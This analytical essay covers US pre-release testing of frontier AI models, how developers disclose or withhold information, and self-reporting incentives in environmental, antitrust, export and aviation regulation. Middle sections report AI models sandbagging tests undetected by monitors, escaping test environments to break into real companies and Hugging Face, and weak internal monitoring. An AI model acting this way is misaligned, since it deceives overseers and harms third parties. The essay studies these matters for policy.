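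Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. It explained that only a set of US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. By contrast, UK AISI and US agencies had both tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch, though the US agencies may have gone first then too.

*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* had raised this possibility based on the order's wording. The government's 30 days come before a developer shares its model with other trusted partners, not just before public release, so they could shut out UK AISI and independent testers. In October, Conner still listed whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments as one of its unknowns.

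By then the administration had reportedly changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, it removed a useful check, because it is harder for a developer to understate its model's abilities when two agencies test the model separately before release.

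### Which changes the government caused

The table gives a judgment on each of the main changes in what developers did.

| Change | Likely cause | Main reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organizations (April) | At first, Anthropic's own choice | It came before the May agreements and the June order |
| Anthropic releases one model with two levels of safeguards (June 9) | Unclear | Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the order, but had also spent weeks in talks with officials |
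| Anthropic disables both versions (June 12) | Government | It acted the same day, under a legal directive |
| Anthropic tightens Fable's classifier (June) | Mostly government | It considered the bypass minor but blocked it while the controls were in force |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to partners (June 26) | Government | OpenAI cited the request and had planned an open launch |
| Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI (September) | Probably government | The White House wanted American agencies to test first |

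Most of these judgments rest on timing, which is strong evidence when a developer reverses itself within hours or days of a specific demand, but weak evidence for slower changes. Anthropic reports that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, a period that began before the order and included the argument over the draft. The company may have wanted to satisfy officials, or it may have been nervous about giving the public a version of a model that was very capable at hacking. Similarly, a developer that became more careful in August might have been reacting to the framework, or to the news that AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier, which Stanciuc mentions in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

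While the limit is secret, researchers can't check whether models cluster just below it. Developers also release only a few frontier models a year, so there would be little data even if the limit were public.

Comparing developers who are covered by the rule with those who are not has become slightly more promising, because the August framework does not cover open models. A researcher could check whether closed models took longer to reach the public after August while open ones did not. But open models were also less capable, so their developers had less reason to hold them back. The fairest comparison would be within a company that makes both kinds. Even then, the researcher would need to know when the company finished each model, and outsiders seldom have that information.

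The US government can quickly change who gets a model and when. None of these episodes provides public evidence that a developer trained a model to be worse at hacking to avoid review, though outsiders would struggle to recognize a quietly weakened model. Anthropic put restrictions around its model and gave selected partners fuller access, as one would expect when customers value the dangerous capability.

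### Did the June directive discourage openness?

The government's actions in June may have taught other developers to say less about their models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned publicly in April that its model was dangerously good at hacking, and the warning helped lead to the order. It then let two governments test Fable's safeguards before release and admitted in advance that the safeguards weren't perfect. Three days after the launch, it lost both products because of a letter that contained no explanation.

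The other reading is that, if the administration's account is right, Anthropic got into trouble by promising too much and then responding badly, and other developers should learn to take outsiders' reports seriously. Officials had known about Mythos for two months and hadn't stopped either June release. They issued the directive after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards and Anthropic declined to withdraw the model.

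Developers' later actions fit the second reading better. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model." A company that had just learned to hide its strengths would be unlikely to publish that. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit new ways around Fable's safeguards. In September, OpenAI disclosed in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model could underperform on tests without alerting its monitors, even though this was unlikely to appeal to customers.

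Developers also have good reasons to publicize their models' hacking ability. Doing so attracts customers, and companies with the most capable models get to advise officials on the rules, as Anthropic did for ten weeks.

The reporting model supports the same conclusion for a public product. A developer benefits from hiding a result only if nobody else is likely to find it, and Amazon's report reached the White House two days after Fable's launch. So many outsiders try to break a new model that a developer concealing a weak safeguard can expect exposure fairly soon. The incentives are different for a model that never leaves the company, because outsiders can't test it.

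This is still only modest evidence about honesty, because companies don't publicize what they omit. A developer could keep praising its model's software skills while leaving out a worrying result about pathogens. Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation are also hard to interpret, because it announced them on the day the government lifted the controls.

Developers may also have concluded that their treatment depends on staying friendly with the White House. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months, and it suspects the administration of punishing its enemies, though it allows that the June action may have been legitimate. But officials also limited OpenAI's release, and OpenAI had no such dispute, so retaliation can't be the whole explanation. If developers do believe their treatment depends on politics, they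 may see little value in writing a more careful report.

A clear standard for judging how serious a bypass is would help with this. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates the technique low, but officials who disagreed would at least have to explain which score they thought was wrong.

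### A threshold that developers cannot see

Developers can design a model around a published threshold more easily than a secret one. Keeping the test questions private also stops them from training models on those questions, whether to pass the test or fail it.

The order partly undermines this secrecy by letting developers ask about models they are still working on. Suppose a developer has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, which tracks the classified one closely. It asks in turn about versions that score 50, 75 and 62, and learns that the government would cover only the one that scores 75, so the limit is somewhere between 62 and 75. Each answer halves the range, so five answers would narrow it to about three points. Officials could refuse to answer so many questions, and nobody has reported a developer trying this. But a company with many versions and regular contact with the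 government has a much better chance of finding the limit than a newcomer.

If the reported standard of "state-of-the-art" ability means being at least as good as the best models already available, the threshold for review rises whenever someone releases a better one. A developer could then also avoid review by waiting for a rival to release a stronger model first.

Ball objected that most employees of AI developers have no security clearance, so if the threshold is classified, the researchers training a model can't know whether the order applies to it. Sacks said the order was meant only for models with large jumps in hacking ability, like Mythos, and not for small updates such as the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* finds no such limit in the order's text and describes that update as a substantial improvement in hacking ability. Ramkumar's sources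 also expected companies and officials to disagree about which models are state of the art.

The order also sets no firm deadline for deciding whether it covers a model, as the policy analyst Neil Chilson pointed out. A developer could wait for an answer before the 30 days begin. After what happened to Fable, a large company's safest course is probably to submit any model that might qualify. Examiners would learn more, but they would also spend time on models that pose little danger.

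Secrecy makes the government's mistakes harder to find as well. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch an error, and that the government has published no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who supported the order, suggested that the NSA keep its questions secret but let anyone submit a model to be tested on them. Developers would then learn their results without seeing the questions. They could also more easily aim just below the threshold, so examiners would need to look closely at models that narrowly missed it.

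## Documents showing what AI developers keep internal or leave out

Researchers could audit drug makers because the FDA held a fuller record than the public did. No outsider holds such a record for an AI company. But in 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, read private versions of Anthropic's risk reports and could compare them with the public ones. Anthropic also described some models that it never released. These sources allow a small audit, mostly of one company. Anthropic's omissions are the best known partly because it let METR see so much, so they aren't evidence that it leaves out more than its rivals.

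### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the models the company had by July 15, including an internal one it called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's judgment that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Employees used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, generating data and multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

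Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. This is plausible, because preparing a model for the public costs money that a slightly better model may not earn back. But if employees use a model heavily, the company has deployed it for safety purposes, even if it began as an experiment.

Keeping Model 2 internal also meant that the June order set no date for government access. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic kept it internal for this reason, and a company hiding a model from examiners would be unlikely to describe it in a public report. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how many of Anthropic's widely used internal models were never released to the public before and after June 2026. A rise could mean that Anthropic was avoiding review, but it could also mean that the company was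 more worried about danger.

In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached "critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its own safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It therefore slowed the model's release and paused some of its work on it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. It announced a broad release but limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports.

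Concern about danger is the best-supported motive for OpenAI's pause in development. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment," meaning that they sometimes acted against their intended goals. Avoiding government review is a less likely motive, because only a release triggers a review. Competition and cost mostly gave OpenAI reasons not to pause, since a delay loses sales and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It did have a business reason to pause, which was to keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would otherwise have left.

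Government review may still account for some of Astra's delay, since OpenAI reportedly held back its latest products in August while officials finished their framework. OpenAI has not said publicly how much of the delay, if any, came from waiting for officials and how much came from its own safety work.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, employees at the two companies were asking whether any future frontier model should be released to the public. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with these debates. Many employees no longer believed that their strongest models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

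The anonymous employees Mills spoke to cited danger, not government review, as the reason for keeping models internal. Saying that a product is too powerful to sell can also be good advertising. But even if the employees are sincere, keeping dangerous models internal would exempt those models from a review that depends on release, so officials would see only the less worrying ones.

Reviewing models only before public release would leave a serious gap, because some risks are greater inside the company. In its August report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use. An internal model may have access to the company's code and help train its successor. Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally and monitors what they do afterwards, but other developers may not take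 these precautions. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'* that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that regulation should cover risky uses inside companies as well as public releases.

### The gap between internal and public models

*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, a November 2026 forum post by Brinton, estimated how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. The estimate uses a METR chart that scores models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton averaged the daily difference between the internal and public scores from late February to late September.

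For example, if the best internal model was 7 points ahead for 100 days and a new release cut its lead to 3 points for the next 100, the average gap would be 5. Brinton's actual average was also about 5 points. Counting the period when the export controls kept Fable offline raised it to 5.4, and another adjustment lowered it to 4.5.

Judging by the difference between 5 and 5.4, the June directive accounts for roughly 7% of the gap, although Brinton's rounding makes even that uncertain. Most of the gap must have other causes, including normal release preparation time and Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview. This calculation can't detect less visible effects of review, such as a launch that Anthropic postponed while it talked to officials.

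A gap in points is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores are rising. A 5-point gap is a five-month lead if the best models gain one point a month, but a lead of only two and a half months if they gain two. If scores start rising faster and the gap in points stays the same, the public is fewer months behind, even though the internal models are just as far ahead in ability.

The gap between public and internal models affects what outsiders can learn about the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Including the newest ones raised the estimated rate of improvement from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier level.

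Government delays can widen the gap between the models a developer uses internally and those the public can use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an informal essay, cites the controls on Fable, the limited launch of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's own restrictions on Mythos as examples. It tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless development slows down too. The argument is strongest when the company keeps using the delayed model internally, but a delay can still prevent harm if the main danger is criminals using the model.

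### Omissions from Anthropic's risk reports

In a February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers of the public version would have had trouble judging this because much of the evidence was private.

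*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) more directly compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

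The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how easily the real figure could be higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. The antidepressant articles similarly put an accurate but flattering result first, except that Anthropic had an interest in a low number.

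Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, in a filing for its stock offering, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

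A wish to avoid government review does not explain the August wording well, because the June order concerns hacking ability and a higher estimate of research speed would not have brought a model under it. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarming headlines or the consequences of its own policy, or it may have reported its best guess too briefly. Its later announcement makes it less likely that it was determined to hide the threshold, but METR had already published its doubts by then.

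METR's broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out the same day. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, measurements from its training runs and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of its team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

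Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its conclusions, so readers know where evidence is missing. METR wrote that readers still had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

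The stated reason for the redactions is credible, since details of how a company doubled its pace would be very useful to a rival. But a company that wanted to play down the danger would redact much the same material, because the best evidence of rapid acceleration is also the best guide to achieving it. Readers therefore can't tell from the redactions whether the motive is competition or a wish to avoid scrutiny. It would help to know whether Anthropic would show the full evidence to officials who are bound to keep it secret, since fear of rivals would be a poor reason to refuse them.

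Outsiders can sometimes estimate a figure without seeing the private evidence. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued from Anthropic's public statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa concluded that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had more than doubled what an individual researcher could do. This estimate does not measure the pace of the whole company, which also depends on computing power and which experiments succeed.

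### Withheld examples and missed incidents

METR had less access for its October review, which covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

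The reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, they thought its monitoring of internal models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest case in these reviews of missing details making a developer look safer.

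Anthropic may have withheld examples of monitoring failures for safety reasons, since they could teach someone, or a future model, how to evade monitoring. It may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment. A summary of how often monitoring failed, and how badly, would reveal much less about how to evade it, so safety would be a less convincing reason for a company to withhold one.

Some omissions are accidental. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, for such cases. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment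 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

Anthropic discovered an incident it hadn't known about because it had to gather its records for an outside review. The first search had covered only 0.03% as many transcripts as the second. Rules against concealment would not have helped, because Anthropic wasn't concealing anything.

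Anthropic has also reported failures that outsiders would have struggled to discover. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious item in the August report. The disclosure is evidence that Anthropic does not hide everything it can, but it came months after the gap had closed, when reporting it no longer threatened a launch. Similarly, AveXis told the FDA about altered data only after the agency had approved its drug.

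Evidence about other developers is thinner. In early 2026 METR also studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Developers can evidently let outsiders publish useful findings about internal models, but all four had agreed to take part, and a company with more to hide could have declined.

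### What state laws require

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to publish information about those practices. It also gives officials some means of checking. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. The law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

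SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about a month to do that many. A developer must publish a short report when it releases a model above this threshold, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

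Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model above the threshold. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. The public doesn't see those summaries, but they inform officials about models that may never be released. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security if they explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years.

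New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, also covers large developers of models above 10^26 operations and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Singer and colleagues warn that much will depend on how California implements its law, including which companies it covers and how much detail it requires. They also think California will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research, which could happen inside a company before any release.

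### Are developers staying below the computing line?

On December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent progress, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power the models used.

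If California counts operations as Anthropic does, its law requires no release report for most of the year's Claude models. The law would still cover Anthropic as a company if it had trained even one model above the computing threshold. The requirement for internal-risk summaries also applies only to models above the threshold, so it could miss a very capable internal model that took less computing to train. A fixed threshold will cover fewer dangerous models as developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations.

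California counts the operations used for a model's original training and later modifications, but it is less clear whether it counts those another model uses to produce training data. Anthropic used Model 2 to generate data. If such operations don't count, a company could train a successor below the threshold while relying on a great deal of uncounted computing.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other developer has stayed below 10^26 operations to avoid these laws. Efficient training saves money and time whether or not a law exists. Staying below the threshold also has little legal benefit, because Anthropic already publishes long safety reports and one larger model would bring the company under the law anyway. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, so a model just below California's threshold would still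 face the stricter European rules.

Kaplan's statement also doesn't show how far below the limit the models were. Models clustered at 95% of the limit would look as suspicious as Nvidia's H20, while models at 30% would not. Outsiders could check this only if developers published the number of operations used for each model. Even then, a cluster might reflect the size of a company's data centers. Internal plans showing that managers had cut a training run short to stay below the limit would be more convincing.

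## Evidence from other fields on rewarding honest reports

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several of its failures, including the gap in its biology filters, although no law rewarded it for this. Governments in other fields do reward such disclosures, usually with a lower penalty. Economists have worked out when this offer should lead companies to report their failures, and researchers have compared how companies behaved with and without it. Governments didn't choose at random which companies would get the offer, so these comparisons all leave some doubt about whether it caused the differences in behavior.

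### When it pays to confess

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement. Suppose the fine for an illegal chemical spill is $10 million and the agency detects one spill in five. The expected cost of staying silent is then $2 million. If the fine for a self-reported spill is just under $2 million, any company that knows it has had a spill does better to report it. The developer in the earlier example on testing and reporting made the same comparison.

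A company that causes a spill expects to pay about $2 million whether or not it reports the spill, so the lower fine for reporting doesn't make spills more attractive. The agency no longer has to find the companies that come forward, and those companies pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one. But the agency has to keep investigating silent companies at the old rate, or companies will stop reporting. Most of those investigations will find nothing, which makes them vulnerable to budget cuts.

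Leniency works badly when the chance of detection is very low. If the agency detects one spill in a hundred, a company that hides a spill pays only $100,000 on average, so the fine for a reported spill must be even lower. Companies may well report spills if the fine is that low, but they will also have little reason to prevent them.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument concerns companies that know what they have done. A company that hasn't checked for a spill, like the developer that hadn't tested its model, also needs an incentive to check, either a larger discount that covers the cost of checking or a penalty for not checking.

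### Companies that reported their own pollution

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. If a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it promptly and fixes it, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. If the company finds the violation some other way but still reports and fixes it promptly, the agency cuts that part by 75%. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and it excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

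Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared industrial facilities that reported their own violations with similar facilities that did not. Facilities that reported violations and promised to police themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Toffel and Short also found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from these facilities, apparently treating self-reporting as a sign of good management.

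That second finding makes the first harder to interpret. If inspectors visit a plant half as often, they will record fewer violations even if the plant is no cleaner. The measure of accidental toxic releases is less vulnerable to this, because companies have to report releases whether or not an inspector comes, but it relies on the companies' own figures. Facilities also chose whether to report their own violations. A plant that had just hired a better manager might both report old violations and have fewer new ones, even if the discount caused neither.

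In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records but none at facilities with a history of problems. A confession may therefore be a poor reason to inspect a habitual offender less.

Companies may also report violations that hardly matter. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies reported to the EPA with those the agency found itself. The self-reported ones were typically minor, and many were failures to file or keep records. Companies may have been trying to win goodwill by admitting to minor violations, or their audits may be better at finding missing paperwork than illegal pollution. The comparison doesn't show which, but either way the number of self-reports is a poor measure of how much serious pollution the agency has learned about.

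Continued scrutiny seems to help companies keep their promises. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes research by Short on hundreds of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, which found that watching companies worked better than warning them. If so, regulators who reward a confession with less scrutiny may undo some of its benefit.

### Cartel members that confess first

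A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Since August 1993, the first member to report a cartel to the US Justice Department has automatically escaped prosecution if no investigation had begun, and it may still escape if one has. The protection extends to employees who cooperate, but prosecutors can charge everyone else involved.

This gives each member reason to fear the others as well as the government. If prosecutors working alone have a 5% chance of catching a cartel, and there is a 40% chance that another member confesses, a silent member's chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 43%. According to Justice Department officials, applications for leniency rose from about one a year before the reform to more than one a month after it.

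More confessions don't necessarily mean fewer cartels, and nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) therefore worked out how discoveries should change over time if the reform succeeded. For example, if 100 cartels exist and the government discovers 10% of them a year, it finds 10. If the reform raises that rate to 16%, the government finds 16 in the first year. If the greater risk then discourages companies from forming cartels and the number falls to 50, it finds only 8 a year. A rise in discoveries followed by a fall below the original level therefore suggests that the reform improved both detection and deterrence.

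In the complete set of US criminal cartel cases over 20 years, Miller found that the number of cases rose soon after the reform and later fell. The early rise is fairly good evidence that the reform had an effect, because it came so soon afterward. The later fall is weaker evidence of deterrence, because the surviving cartels may have become better at hiding, or prosecutors may have brought fewer cases because they spent more of their time on large international ones. Brenner (2009) studied the European program of 1996 and did not find similar evidence that it deterred cartels.

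Leniency can also weaken the rest of enforcement. Prosecutors who are busy with confessions have less time to look for cartels whose members all stay silent, so those members are less likely to be caught. Another risk comes from offering a company already caught in one cartel a discount for revealing a second. In theory, the company could form a cartel in some minor product just to have something to confess, and the confession would appear as a success in the government's statistics.

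Confessing to a cartel can still be expensive when the government waives its own penalty, because customers can sue. In the United States, they can normally recover three times their losses from cartel members, though since 2004 a company with leniency has been able to limit what it owes by helping them. A statement made to prosecutors could also become evidence in such a suit, and the OECD (2023), an organization of mostly rich countries, considers how governments can protect these statements from disclosure in court.

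### Exporters that report themselves

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, has long reduced penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. In 2022 it promised to resolve minor cases within 60 days, usually with a warning letter or no action. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg writes in *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations, Their Own and Others* that this sped up cases but didn't change the number of disclosures.

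In April 2023 the bureau began treating a company's deliberate failure to report a significant violation as a reason for a harsher penalty. Previously, such a company had only given up its discount. The bureau also began giving companies credit for reporting competitors, which they could use if they later faced a penalty themselves. An exporter that stayed silent therefore had to worry that a rival would report it, much as a cartel member does.

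Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement, reported the first results in a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). Disclosures of potentially serious violations were nearly 80% higher in fiscal year 2023 than in 2022, while the total number of disclosures stayed at nearly 500. Industry tips between April and December rose 33% over the same months a year earlier. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* summarizes a later speech, in which Axelrod reported that serious disclosures were nearly 70% higher in the 18 months after the announcement than in the 18 months before.

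The number of disclosures did not change after handling became faster in 2022, while the later threat against companies that stayed silent came with a rise in serious disclosures. This contrast is suggestive. But fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022, so more than half of it had passed before the new policy. The 18-month comparison avoids that problem, though others remain. The US government had imposed sweeping restrictions on exports to Russia in 2022 and on chips for China that October, so companies had more rules they could violate. The bureau itself also decided which disclosures were serious, and Axelrod, who was defending his own policy, gave percentages without the underlying counts.

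Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* describes the vast majority of disclosures as minor or technical. A company loses little by reporting a mislabeled form, and may hope to look cooperative if something worse comes up later. Since January 2024 the bureau has asked companies to combine minor violations into one short submission each quarter. This saves both sides time, but later disclosure totals aren't comparable with earlier ones.

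The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the new policy into its regulations in September 2024. Its rule, *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), also removed the limits on fines in less serious cases. Under the old limits, a company that disclosed an illegal $100 million sale might have paid no more than $125,000, or 0.125% of the sale. Removing the limits made it riskier for companies to hide violations, but it also made the fine for disclosing one harder to predict.

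The rule's new penalty for not disclosing a violation applies only to a company that has found one. Axelrod said that companies couldn't avoid deciding whether to disclose by "self-blinding", meaning refusing to investigate, because the bureau also considers the quality of a company's compliance program when it sets a penalty. That gives companies some reason to investigate, but a weak program is only one factor among many, and the bureau has to catch the company first.

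Civil and criminal penalties then rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. A few large cases can produce such a jump, so a typical violator was not necessarily 20 times as likely to be penalized. David Peters, who now runs export enforcement, still considers the penalties in the law "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The usual maximum for each violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater.

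Companies that confess still pay fines, sometimes large ones. According to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), Exyte, which builds chip factories, disclosed its own violations and paid $1.5 million, while the legal maximum was over $5 million. If Exyte had cared only about the fine and expected to pay $5 million if caught, confessing would have been worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was above 30%. With an expected fine of $3 million, the chance would have needed to be above 50%. The bureau has about 150 agents for the whole country, by Axelrod's count, so many companies could reasonably think their chances of getting caught are lower than that.

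The prospect of avoiding prosecution may persuade companies to report their own violations. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes a foreign company that disclosed its violations, cooperated fully and fixed its procedures. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, but the bureau imposed a $36 million civil penalty over exports to a restricted Chinese company. Some executives would gladly pay that to avoid a criminal case, but others may decide that disclosure is too expensive. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the government penalizes self-disclosure more aggressively, companies may prefer to resolve problems internally.

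### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction to descend. Another airline's crew had nearly crashed after making the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning hadn't reached the pilots who crashed. *NASA ASRS Reports*, by the pilots' association AOPA, traces the American reporting system to this failure to share the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, decided that people would report more freely to another organization, so NASA began collecting the reports in April 1976.

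Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which acts as a third party between them and the regulator, as the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains. According to Angle of Attack, a flight-training company, NASA removes names before analyzing a report, and the FAA doesn't see individual reports. NASA can therefore warn the industry about a confusing runway sign, for example, without telling the FAA which pilot misread it.

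The pilot also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from a controller who saw the plane at the wrong altitude. The FAA can still record a violation, as the law firm Shackelford notes in *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported in time, normally within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot is unqualified. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* adds that the pilot must not have had another violation in the previous five years.

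Reporting an honest mistake to NASA therefore has almost no downside for a pilot, and the report helps if the pilot is caught. Even a small chance of detection is enough to make filing worthwhile. An exporter, by contrast, has to weigh a certain fine for reporting against an uncertain one for staying silent.

NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, an aviation training company. This shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers, but the count doesn't measure how much the reports have improved safety. Accident rates have fallen greatly since 1976, but they have also fallen in countries with different reporting systems, and aircraft, training and navigation have all improved. There was also no group of pilots without the program to compare against.

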